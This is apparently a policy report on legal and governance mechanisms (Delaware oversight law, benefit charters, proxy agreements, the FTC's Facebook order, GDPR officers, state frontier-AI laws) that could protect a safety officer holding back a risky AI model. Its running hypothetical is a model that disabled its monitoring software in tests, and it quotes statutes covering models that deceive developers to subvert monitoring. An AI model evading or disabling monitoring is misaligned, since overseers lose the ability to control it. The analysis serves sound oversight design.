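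*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) takes its facts from the shareholders' complaint and company records, as rulings at that stage do. No board committee was specifically responsible for airplane safety. Employees had complained formally to management about the plane, and an internal analysis had found that it would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software. Neither the complaints nor the analysis reached the board before the first crash.

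After the first crash, Boeing's chief executive waited about a week to write to the board and treated the crash as a public relations problem. In February 2019 the board formally resolved to delay its own investigation. The executives who led engineering and safety for Boeing's commercial airplanes first presented to the board in April, after the second crash. One director then recalled that every board meeting at Medtronic had begun with product quality and safety.

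Zurn let both kinds of Caremark claim against the directors proceed. The directors settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, one of the largest settlements ever in a suit of this type. The sum is large for a group of directors but small for a company. In the 90-day example, where each day of delay costs $42 million, it would cover less than six days.

Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to decide for itself whether to sue them. In 2023 another Delaware judge ruled, in a case about McDonald's, that officers also owe a duty of oversight within their areas of responsibility. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* explains that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information and report red flags to the board. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Matera, 2026)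 notes that the ruling has fueled debate about how far such liability might expand.

The McDonald's ruling may be the most useful part of this law for a safety officer. If the safety officer is a corporate officer and the chief executive tells them to keep quiet, they can reply that the law requires them to inform the board. A chief executive who keeps the board uninformed also risks being sued. Mondaq's *Delaware court denies dismissal of Caremark oversight claims in Teligent case* describes a ruling that let claims proceed against a drug company's chief executive and chief scientific officer, who had allegedly failed to tell the board about known regulatory problems. The judge dismissed the claims against the finance chief, whose job did not cover those problems.

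### When a written warning becomes a red flag

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off another Boeing 737 in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case. Since the crashes, the board had created a safety committee of independent experts, and directors discussed safety at every meeting. The shareholders filled 95 pages with warnings from the board's own reports, but Zurn thought these might show only that the reporting system was working. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley quote the ruling in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*: "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." Their law firm represented Boeing.

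According to *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, by Yim, Cohen and Weiden, a warning must meet four conditions to count as a red flag under the Boeing decision. The directors must have seen it. It must have made the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. It must have pointed to misconduct similar to what later caused the harm. And it must concern more than a routine business risk.

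A monthly safety report with a worrying line on page 40 would meet few of these conditions. The officer in the 90-day example could do much better by sending every director a short memo. In it, the officer would explain that the model had switched off its monitoring software in tests, describe the accident that might follow, identify any law or published safety commitment that a release would breach, and ask the board to vote before the launch date. The officer should also ask for the memo to go into the minutes, in case shareholders later seek the company's records. The Boeing shareholders used their legal right to inspect such records, and Zurn quoted directors' emails at length in the opinion.

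A 2025 decision about Regions Bank suggests that a court could take such a memo seriously. Yim and colleagues report that the judge treated a former executive's whistleblower complaint as a red flag, although Delaware courts had usually regarded such complaints as only accusations. The Regions board had allegedly taken a year and a half to end an illegal practice while it planned how to replace the revenue. A board that kept selling a dangerous model until a replacement was ready would be in a similar position.

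Directors can estimate what the memo adds to their risk. Suppose, as in the example, that releasing the model carries a 10 percent chance of an accident. Suppose also that without the memo there is a 5 percent chance that a lawsuit after the accident would end in a settlement as large as Boeing's, and that the memo raises this to 30 percent. The directors' expected liability rises from

0.10 × 0.05 × $237.5 million ≈ $1.2 million

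to

0.10 × 0.30 × $237.5 million ≈ $7.1 million.

The extra $5.9 million, which insurance might cover, is tiny next to the $3.8 billion cost of the hold. But directors do not pay for the hold themselves, so a few million dollars of possible liability, and the prospect of a judge quoting their emails in an opinion, may still influence them.

The memo gives directors a stronger reason to examine the danger than to stop the release. If they meet, question the officer, hire an expert and then approve the launch, a court will probably treat the decision as a business judgment, even if it turns out badly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026) stresses that even gross negligence is not enough for liability. But having a formal oversight process does not always protect directors. *The Ungovernable Machine* cites an earlier case in which the court let a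 suit proceed against directors of Kandi Technologies, an electric-vehicle parts maker, whose audit committee had allegedly failed to act on years of warnings from auditors.

A further difficulty in an AI case is that Delaware courts distinguish between breaking the law and taking a business risk. They dismissed a suit against directors of the software company SolarWinds over a major 2020 cyberattack. Unless a statute or regulation covers it, a model's unexplained behavior may look more like SolarWinds' security weakness than Blue Bell's contaminated food. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, May 2026) said that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI risk.

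### What legal scholars make of the charter

The best argument for a public-benefit charter is that it lets directors consider the public's interest as well as shareholders'. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong person to control a public forum, but his offer was so high that rejecting it would have breached their duties to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest against the price. With such a charter, an AI company's board could likewise reject a rich buyer who planned to dismantle its safety team.

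In the same article, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when pursuing the public benefit became costly. The few listed companies with this status, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller than OpenAI and Anthropic, so their experience offers little guidance on a hold with billions of dollars at stake.

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (abstract on LexBlog), Andrew Muchin Goldblatt argues that Delaware's public-benefit corporation statute works backward at OpenAI. Delaware wrote the statute for profit-seeking companies that wanted to add a public purpose, so it protects directors who depart from profit. OpenAI started with the public purpose and added profit, so the same protection covers directors who depart from the mission, and courts have no benchmark for deciding when they have gone too far.

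His criticism applies more to OpenAI's commercial decisions than to a dispute over a hold. OpenAI's rule against weighing investors' interests in safety decisions gives a court a clearer standard than a general duty to balance competing interests, if someone with the right to sue brings a case.

Goldblatt also thinks that leaders' convictions matter more than legal form. He compares how Anthropic and OpenAI responded to demands from the Defense Department in February 2026. Anthropic resisted at great commercial risk, while OpenAI did not visibly resist, although its governance structure was more elaborate. One episode cannot establish a general rule, but it fits what happened later that year, when executives at both companies chose to delay models without anyone suing them. Goldblatt does credit governance structures with making failures visible and costly.

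Fried and Reiter (2026) worry in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that people with power to enforce a public purpose may use it badly. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that chose its own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would end sales by the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever's investors lost billions of dollars in market value during the resulting fight, and Unilever then gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, which was the opposite of what the board wanted.

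Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 as a second such failure. That classification is debatable, because WilmerHale found that safety was not the reason for the dismissal. Their warning is still a good reason to give a backer a specific task. A board that can enforce only a hold with stated test conditions has less room for a crusade than one that can act on any view of what benefits humanity.

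Other scholars expect the opposite failure. Fried and Reiter cite a 2025 Harvard Law Review note, part of *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, which argues that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic may drift toward profit because their employees own shares and want the price to rise. The charter by itself does not give directors shareholder backing or financial leverage, and Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, whom Fried and Reiter also cite, regard directors appointed to advance the public interest as "largely symbolic" when they lack either.

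### The charter on the six tests

| Test | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | None | The duty to balance does not restrict management's power to dismiss the officer |
| Resources | None | The statute does not require a safety budget or staff |
| Information | Weak | Officers must raise serious dangers with the board, but shareholders may wait two years for a report |
| Enforcement | Weak | Large enough shareholders can sue, but courts defer to informed directors |
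| Durability | Weak | Directors and a majority of the voting stock can end the status unless the charter requires more |
| Willingness | Uncertain | Directors may accept a costly hold but need not do so |

A company could improve several of these ratings by amending its charter. Section 365 lets it classify a failure to balance interests as disloyalty, which would expose directors to damages. Section 366 lets it require a public report every year and an outside standard for measuring progress. The charter could also require a two-thirds vote to drop public-benefit status, and the board's consent before management dismisses a safety officer during a hold.

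### The 90-day hold, with and without the directors

Suppose the company in the 90-day example is a listed Delaware public benefit corporation with no such amendments and no nonprofit or trust above it. The safety officer sends the memo, and the directors vote to keep the hold. The hold costs the company $3.8 billion in sales but avoids an expected loss of $1 billion to the company itself. If lost sales count as lost profit, shareholders are about $2.8 billion worse off. An investor with $2 million of stock sues.

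The directors should win. They can tell the court that they read the test results and weighed the $10 billion in expected damage to society. Directors of an ordinary company would have to justify holding the model back as good for shareholders in the long run, for instance because an accident would ruin the company's reputation. Courts usually accept that reasoning too, so the charter's main advantage is that the directors can give their real reason. The charter would help them more if a bidder offered a high price for the company in order to release the model at once.

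Suppose the directors side with the chief executive. They question the officer for an afternoon, hear that the company's other safeguards should catch the behavior, and vote to release the model the next morning. The officer has no legal claim as an officer. If the officer owns enough stock to sue as a shareholder, a judge would have to decide overnight whether the board's choice was irrational, and would most likely refuse to intervene. Management could dismiss the officer that week.

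If the accident then happened, shareholders would sue and use the memo as evidence, but the directors would probably be protected because they had spent an afternoon asking questions. The shareholders' case would be much stronger if the chief executive had hidden the memo from the board, or if the directors had refused to discuss it. Even then, the remedy would come late. Zurn's ruling against Boeing's directors came two and a half years after the second crash.

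## How have governments backed people inside private companies?

Lawsuits against directors usually come after the damage, but governments have sometimes acted earlier by giving someone inside a company a position or power that management cannot easily take away. They have done this at foreign-owned defense contractors, Facebook, companies that handle Europeans' personal data, Boeing and U.S. Steel. None of these cases concerns AI safety, but most involve someone whose job is to object and a company that would profit from their silence.

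### Proxy holders at defense contractors

The US Defense Department often buys classified work from American companies with foreign owners. According to the department's *National Industrial Security Program* (2014), a company under foreign control or influence cannot get a facility clearance, which is permission to handle classified material, until it takes measures to limit that influence. If a minority foreign investor can choose a director, the company must usually add at least one outside director, a US citizen whom the department approves. If the foreign investor controls the company, the outside directors must outnumber the investor's own, or the investor must give its voting rights to "proxy holders".

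The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs the program, uses a template contract called the *Proxy Agreement*. The owner nominates at least three people with no previous ties to the company or the owner, and they take office only when DCSA approves them. These proxy holders become directors, appoint and remove the other directors, and vote the owner's shares as if they were their own. The owner keeps a veto over a few decisions, such as a merger or a bankruptcy filing. When a proxy holder leaves, the remaining ones nominate a successor.

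The owner can remove a proxy holder without DCSA's agreement only for gross negligence or willful misconduct, and must notify the agency at least 20 days beforehand. The company pays the proxy holders, but nobody can change their pay while they serve, so the owner cannot use it to punish or reward their decisions.

Each company must have a facility security officer, a more junior employee who oversees how it protects classified information. The company cannot remove this officer without first telling the chair of its security committee, who is a proxy holder, and getting the chair's consent. This is the most useful clause for an AI safety officer because management needs the agreement of someone it cannot dismiss, much as the Navy secretary needs the energy secretary's agreement to remove the director of Naval Reactors.

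The security officer must also try to ensure that DCSA learns of any known violation or attempted violation of the agreement. Only DCSA can end the agreement, and after a serious breach the government can cancel the company's classified contracts, revoke its clearance or bar it from all federal contracts.

Verstein (2018), in *The Corporate Governance of National Security*, studied the program through interviews and freedom-of-information requests. The program covered about 400 companies, and government-approved directors dominated the board at roughly nine in ten of them. Seventy-six companies had proxy holders. Companies never removed their outside directors. A former senior official knew of no removal in five years, and thought removal would require something like a director never attending a board meeting.

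Secure jobs like these also protect people who do them badly. Verstein's interviewees described a retired officer who could not use a laptop and another who spoke in jargon that only his assistant understood.

The restrictions can also lower a company's sale price. In 1992 Thomson-CSF, a company majority-owned by the French government, agreed to pay $450 million for the missile division of LTV, a bankrupt American manufacturer. It withdrew after the Defense Department insisted on a proxy agreement, and the next best offer was $385 million. Investors in an AI company might likewise pay less for shares if they could not overrule its safety officer.

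Proxy holders are not always as independent as their agreement requires. GAO found one whose consulting company did substantial business with the foreign owner. Another had become the contractor's chief executive, at almost six times a proxy holder's pay. That broke the agreement, but the Defense Department did not notice immediately, and the person remained a proxy holder even after the department found out.

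It is hard to tell whether these arrangements have kept secrets safer. Inspectors rated 19 percent of the foreign-influenced companies "commendable" in 2014, compared with 17 percent of the defense industry in 2012. But in a 2011 report, 1.7 percent of these companies received poor ratings, compared with 0.7 percent of other contractors. Verstein adds that officials watch the foreign-influenced companies more closely, so good results may not be due to the companies' boards.

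The US government had earlier tried replacing management. During the Second World War, the Alien Property Custodian, the official in charge of seized enemy assets, removed 80 percent of the board of General Dyestuff, a chemical company, including its president, Ernst Halbach, whom the government considered a front for the enemy. The new managers knew little about dyes, and the company struggled. The Custodian soon brought Halbach back as a consultant, on higher pay than the chief executive.

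If a government put outsiders in charge of safety at an AI company, it could end up depending on the people it meant to restrain. Protecting an officer who already knows the models looks more promising.

### Facebook's compliance officers

In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, fined Facebook $5 billion for violating a 2012 privacy order. The settlement also restricted the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, which other shareholders had been unable to do because he controlled a majority of the votes. Open MIC's *Regulator Fines Facebook $5 Billion, Forces Board Oversight on Privacy* reports that 68 percent of independent shareholders' votes that May were against the board structure, under which Zuckerberg was both chairman and chief executive.

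The FTC required Facebook to appoint compliance officers to run its privacy program. A new privacy committee of independent directors approves these officers, and only that committee can remove them. An independent nominating committee chooses the privacy committee's members. According to the FTC's summary of the order, removing a member takes a supermajority of the board. JD Supra describes an even stricter rule in Facebook's charter, which requires cause and a vote of two-thirds of the shares. Zuckerberg's majority would not meet a two-thirds threshold on its own, and neither would the 50.1 percent of general votes that Anthropic's founders hold through their special share.

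Facebook must review the privacy risks of each new or changed product before launch, and the compliance officers write a quarterly report on these reviews, which the FTC can request. The agency's summary describes no veto for the officers, but the company needs their signatures. Every quarter, the officers and Zuckerberg must separately certify that the company is complying with the privacy program. Anyone who certifies falsely faces personal civil and criminal penalties.

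An officer who believes a launch violates the order can refuse to sign, and the FTC will see that a certificate is missing. Zuckerberg would then have to decide whether to sign a statement that his officer had rejected.

The order also gives the committee an outside source of information. An independent assessor, whom the FTC can approve or remove, reports to the committee every quarter in meetings that management cannot attend.

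Two FTC commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, dissented because they thought the new order against Facebook was too weak. According to the law firm Hunton, Chopra complained that the settlement gave Facebook's leaders "a gift of immunity" for breaking the earlier order.

In May 2023 the FTC accused the company of also violating the new order. It cited gaps the outside assessor had found in the privacy program, and proposed to stop Facebook from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that the company was complying. The company contested the proposal in court. The compliance officers had not prevented the problems, but the assessor had given the regulator evidence it could use. No public dispute has yet tested the officers' protection against dismissal.

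### Data protection officers in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer, who may be an employee or an outside contractor. Under Article 38, the organization must give the officer adequate resources and access to its data. It must not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalize the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

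The officer monitors and advises but cannot forbid anything. The officer's strongest option is to contact the national regulator, which can ban the use of the data.

The protection against dismissal has a gap, since an employer can give another reason. Leistritz, a German company, dismissed its data protection officer within months of the appointment, saying that it was reorganizing and would outsource the work. Under the regulation alone, the officer might have had to prove that this was a pretext. German law is stricter. If a company is required to have a data protection officer, it can dismiss that officer only for "just cause", and German courts held that a reorganization did not qualify.

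In *Leistritz* (2022), the EU's highest court ruled that a country may impose this stricter rule even for dismissals unrelated to the officer's work. But Wiggin, a law firm, notes that national law must not force a company to keep an officer who is no longer qualified or no longer does the job properly.

The court repeated the rule the following year in a case about X-FAB, a chip maker in Dresden. The company's data protection officer also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. According to JD Supra, X-FAB first dismissed him as data protection officer in 2017, at the state regulator's request. The court held that a data protection officer may have other duties, but that there is a conflict of interest if they involve deciding why and how the company processes personal data. Germany's Federal Labour Court then found the two posts incompatible and ruled for X-FAB.

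By the same reasoning, an executive who decides which models an AI company trains should not also be its safety officer. A just-cause rule would help an independent officer more, because management's most likely excuse is "we are reorganizing."

A company that violates Article 38 can be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The company in the 90-day example has revenue of $40 billion, so its maximum fine would be $800 million, about the cost of 19 days of the hold. Even if the company were certain to be fined the maximum, it would save money by dismissing the officer and releasing the model.

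### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner design, but it does not have enough engineers to check everything itself. Federal law lets it delegate part of the work to a manufacturer's staff. At Boeing, the employees who do this work belong to the organization designation authorization (ODA) unit. They work on behalf of the FAA, and Boeing pays them.

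These employees can withhold approvals that Boeing needs before it can certify or deliver an airplane. The Naval Reactors representative in the control room at Shippingport had similar authority and could shut down the plant. But the government employed that representative, so the utility company had no say over the representative's raises.

Fortune (2024) reported that after the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, critics in Congress said Boeing's managers had unduly pressured employees to approve work for the FAA. A Senate Commerce Committee report described "relentless" schedule pressure on production staff. It also described a man who had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while preparing General Electric's engines to pass the same tests.

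Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the law, people who join the unit from 2022 onward need the FAA's approval. Supervisors at makers of large airliners are barred from interfering with the unit's work, for example by making threats or assigning conflicting duties. The FAA can seek civil penalties from supervisors personally if they interfere. Companies may not stop members of the unit from talking to the FAA. The law also ordered a review by outside experts.

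The law did not change the workplace immediately. The FAA surveyed members of the unit from May to July 2021, and 35 percent of those interviewed raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence (Aviacionaldia, 2021). The FAA manager who oversaw Boeing wrote that the company's structure provided "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence" (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

Boeing then reorganized the unit. The outside experts issued their report in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews and seven surveys. AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* says they found fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation than before. But Boeing could still retaliate through pay and through the ranking that decides whom it furloughs first.

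Some Boeing employees told an FAA-appointed panel that they had missed an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing said it strictly prohibits retaliation. An employee who misses a raise can rarely prove why, so a ban on retaliation protects employees much less than taking pay decisions away from the company would.

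The panel also found that the FAA, as well as Boeing, had overruled findings by these employees. An employee who takes a risk by objecting and then sees the regulator side with the company has less reason to object again, even if the regulator had good grounds for disagreeing.

The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) records that the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, most of which were for Boeing. Pressure on Boeing's wider workforce continued. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) obtained a company survey from May 2024 in which only 47 percent responded favorably to the statement that schedule pressure did not lower their team's standards. The survey covered more than the certification unit, but the unit has to judge work done under that pressure.

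### The golden share in U.S. Steel

A golden share gives a government a veto over certain company decisions, however little of the company it owns. European governments have used golden shares more often than the US government has. S&P Global quotes David Plotinsky, who once led the Justice Department's reviews of foreign investment, as saying that it is "not normal" for the government to receive shares in companies it reviews.

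In June 2025 President Donald Trump made a golden share for the U.S. government a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. The government's rights come from an unpublished national security agreement with the two companies and a change to U.S. Steel's charter. Cravath, a law firm, describes a single Class G share that pays nothing and that the government cannot sell. Its holder can appoint one independent director, according to Weil, another law firm. Fortune (2025) reported that U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to close factories, move production or jobs abroad, or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh.

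U.S. Steel's charter gives the veto to Trump personally. The veto passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments when he leaves office, according to Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025). In November 2025 Trump delegated monitoring of the company to an under secretary of commerce.

Within about three months, Trump used the share's authority to halt a planned shutdown at a plant in Granite City, Illinois, according to Paoli (2025). The government did not have to sue, prove a violation or replace a director, because U.S. Steel could not lawfully close the plant without consent.

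This arrangement did not protect any U.S. Steel employee, but an AI company's charter could include a similar veto over the release of any model that its safety officer had put on hold. Whoever held the share could then stop the release even if the chief executive and the whole board wanted it.

The wording of the veto would matter a great deal. At Granite City, a veto over a closure forced the company to continue operations it wanted to stop. If the veto at an AI company also covered decisions to withdraw products, a president who liked a model could stop the company from withdrawing it after it proved dangerous.

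### What made protection real

| Test | Defense proxy agreements | Facebook order | Data protection officer | Boeing's certification unit | U.S. Steel golden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Strong: a proxy holder must consent before the company removes its security officer | Strong: only an independent committee can remove the officers | Partial: the employer needs a reason unrelated to the officer's work, and in Germany just cause | Weak: the FAA approves new members, but Boeing controls furloughs | None: it protects no employee |
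| Resources | Fairly strong: proxy holders have fixed pay and control the board | Partial: the company must fund a privacy program | Partial: the company must provide adequate resources | Weak: Boeing sets pay | None |
| Information | Strong: the security officer reports violations to DCSA | Fairly strong: an assessor meets the committee without management | Partial: the officer has access to the company's data | Fairly strong: members see the work and can talk to the FAA | Weak: one director |
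| Enforcement | Strong: proxy holders run the company, and it can lose its clearance | Moderate: officers can refuse to certify | Weak: officers only advise | Fairly strong: members can withhold approval, but others can overrule them | Strong: listed decisions need consent |
| Durability | Strong: only DCSA can end the agreement | Fairly strong: the order lasts 20 years | Strong: EU law | Strong: federal law | Fairly strong: the share is perpetual |
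| Willingness | Mixed: the department tolerated a proxy holder's conflict of interest | Uncertain | Uncertain | Mixed: the FAA has overruled its own delegates | Uncertain: depends on the president |

Requiring an outsider's consent to a dismissal seems to work better than banning dismissals for bad motives. A data protection officer who relies on the regulation alone has to show why the employer acted, usually after losing the job. At a contractor with proxy holders, the company has to get consent first, so the security officer stays in the job during the dispute. The outsider also needs secure tenure, or management could replace the outsider and then dismiss the officer.

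Preventing management from dismissing the officer is not enough if management still sets the officer's pay, as Boeing's unit found. The Defense Department's template solves this for proxy holders by fixing their pay, but it does not fix the security officer's. An AI company could fix the safety officer's salary and bonus for a whole term and let an independent committee choose the staff who run the safety tests.

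Direct reporting to the authority helped most when it was routine. Facebook's assessor reports every quarter, so a worrying report does not immediately tell a regulator or director that someone has defied management. When a Boeing employee calls the FAA about a manager, everyone involved treats the call as an accusation.

Penalties deter interference only if they exceed what management stands to gain. In the 90-day example the hold costs $3.8 billion, so if management had an even chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $7.6 billion, which few regulators could impose.

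The threat of losing a clearance can be enough to make a company comply if it depends on secret contracts. One director told Verstein that a $2 billion company had to spend $30 million to keep one of its ordinary contracts from undermining its classified ones. A senior Defense Department official responded, "It would have cost you $2 billion to be non-compliant." An AI company with mostly commercial customers has less to lose. Personal penalties, like those for a false certificate at Facebook, suit such a company better, because a chief executive cannot pass a criminal conviction on to the company.

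### By law, settlement or contract

Legislators could apply the data protection and aviation models to AI companies. A statute could require each large developer to have a safety officer, allow the officer's dismissal only for just cause and with an outsider's consent, and penalize managers who interfere. It would cover every large developer in its jurisdiction, including those that would never volunteer, so it would not put the more careful companies at a disadvantage. Legislators would have to agree on it first, which in aviation happened only after two crashes.

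A single regulator can reach a settlement with a single company, but it needs something to bargain with. The FTC had leverage over Facebook because the company had violated an earlier order. The FTC can also act against deceptive business practices, so it could gain similar leverage over an AI company that misled customers about its safety testing. California and Delaware got OpenAI to accept safety conditions without alleging a violation, because OpenAI wanted their cooperation on its restructuring. Both agreements depended on the company needing something from the government at the time.

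The government also obtained the golden share when a company needed something from it, in this case the president's approval of a merger with a foreign buyer. An AI company with no foreign buyer would not need that approval, so the government would need a new law, or some other favor to trade, to obtain a golden share in it.

The quickest way to back a safety officer is through a contract. The clause on the facility security officer is only a few sentences long, and a government agency that buys AI services could put a version of it into its next contract, replacing the duty to protect secrets with a duty to judge whether models are safe. An AI company could also adopt the clause voluntarily by writing into its charter an outside committee's right to refuse consent. Verstein suggests that the government might extend the Defense Department's model to domestic military contractors and to banks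 whose failure would endanger the financial system. As with those banks, outsiders would bear much of the harm from a frontier AI company's mistakes.

Suppose the company in the 90-day example has agreed to a contract with the strongest of these terms. Management cannot dismiss the safety officer or change the officer's pay without the consent of a committee chair approved by a government agency. The officer reports to the agency every month. Before a release, the chief executive and the officer must each certify that no hold is in force, and a false certificate is a crime under existing law on false statements to the government.

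The chief executive wants to release the model anyway, but would need the chair's consent to replace the officer, and the chair has no shares to protect. Releasing the model without the officer's certificate would break the contract, and signing a false one would risk prosecution. The chief executive would probably appeal to the agency instead and argue that the company's other safeguards are enough.

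The outcome would then depend on the agency. It would need staff who could read the failed tests and form their own view of why the model switched off its monitoring software. It would also have to care more about getting the right answer than about getting the model. A defense agency waiting to use a new system could decide that the chief executive had the better argument and waive the contract's terms, even though the officer's job was protected. The Navy faces the same temptation with its reactors, which is why the director of Naval Reactors also answers to the Department of Energy. A similar arrangement for AI could require a second agency that does not use the company's models to agree before anyone lifts a hold early.

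## What do AI laws now offer a safety officer?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws for developers of the most capable AI models. None of them lets a safety officer keep a hold in force after management overrules it. California's law does the most to protect the officer's job, and only the EU's lets a government take a model off the market.

The three American laws share most of their wording. They cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of their duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures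 Act*, or SB 315, takes effect the same day, though its main duties start a year later. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, SB 315 is the first state law to require independent safety audits.

All three define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. The model in the 90-day example, which switched off its monitoring software and might cause $100 billion in damage, could plausibly meet that definition.

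| Law | Deadline for reporting incidents | Protection for the officer | Largest fine | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Ban on retaliation, which the officer can enforce in court | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | None in the act itself | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Ban on retaliation, with no new right to sue | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | None |
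| EU AI Act | 2 to 15 days under its code of practice | EU whistleblower law | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, within the EU |

### If management dismisses the officer

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which is roughly what a safety officer does. A company may not punish such an employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or an internal investigator that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this.

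Because superiors are on that list, a written warning to the chief executive can already count as a protected disclosure. The officer in the 90-day example should therefore explain the hold in a memo that describes the danger in the law's own terms.

Management may dismiss the officer anyway and call it a reorganization, as the German company Leistritz did with its data protection officer. The officer must then show that the warning was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. If the officer does, management has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the officer without the warning. Much of the relevant evidence will be in management's own emails.

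A judge can also grant temporary relief before the trial. The officer only has to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rule, and the judge must consider how the dismissal might frighten other employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. A quick ruling could keep the officer in the job for most of a 90-day hold. Neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Anthropic's Trust has any published power to keep an officer in the job.

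But the order would protect only the officer. Management would still decide whether to hold the model, and could release it before the officer won and returned to work. Management may also still dismiss the officer for unrelated conduct, and could argue that it objected to poor technical judgment rather than to the warning. The list of recipients the officer can warn with legal protection omits journalists and does not clearly include outsiders such as Anthropic's trustees.

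Luskin (2025) credits SB 53 with giving employees a secure channel and requiring companies to remind them of their rights (*California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*). Large developers must let safety staff report concerns anonymously and send them monthly updates. Directors, however, may see these reports only once a quarter. A report filed on the first day of a 90-day hold might reach the board only as the hold expires.

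In SB 315, Illinois copied California's ban on retaliation but left out the rules on evidence, temporary orders and legal fees. The law also creates no private right to sue and does not include retaliation among the offenses that can lead to a fine. An officer in Illinois would have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 leaves in place.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so a safety officer's protection against dismissal has to come from other laws. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, does have a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

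### When the company's own rules become law

Each state law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The attorney general can now sue a company that ignores its own safety policy, whereas before the company risked mainly embarrassment.

This could help the officer a great deal if the framework prohibits releasing a model during a hold. Management would then have to break the law to release the model, and the company's lawyers would probably object before any regulator learned of the dispute. Directors would also have reason to worry, because Delaware courts treat a known violation of law more seriously than a business risk.

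However, none of these laws requires the framework to give the safety officer any such power. The company must describe its internal governance and how it reviews risk assessments when it decides to release a model, but it chooses the rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets leadership reject the safety group's recommendations, so a chief executive who overrules the group can still be complying with the framework.

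Management can also rewrite the framework before acting. The three laws require a company that makes a material change to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but they do not require advance notice or anyone else's consent. Management could remove the officer's veto on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish its reasons four weeks later. An attorney general might argue that the previously published version still bound the company on Tuesday, and the laws do not clearly settle the point. The published reasons must not be materially misleading, so management would take a legal risk if it described the change as routine.

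Making frameworks enforceable may also encourage companies to promise less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays complaints from Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety laws. Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that the new document contains nothing binding on the use of models inside the company. He also objected that the latest version of the policy dropped Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control.

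Dario Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since a detailed rule written for one generation of models may not suit the next. But a state may not be able to enforce the policy that gives Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer a share in the final decision. A safety officer would want that power written into the framework that the state can enforce, along with a clause saying that no amendment applies to a model already under a hold. It would be best to ask for both before any model is in dispute.

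### What the state gets to see

A company must report a critical safety incident to the authorities within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours. The model in the 90-day example might never trigger any of these deadlines. All three states' definitions cover a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

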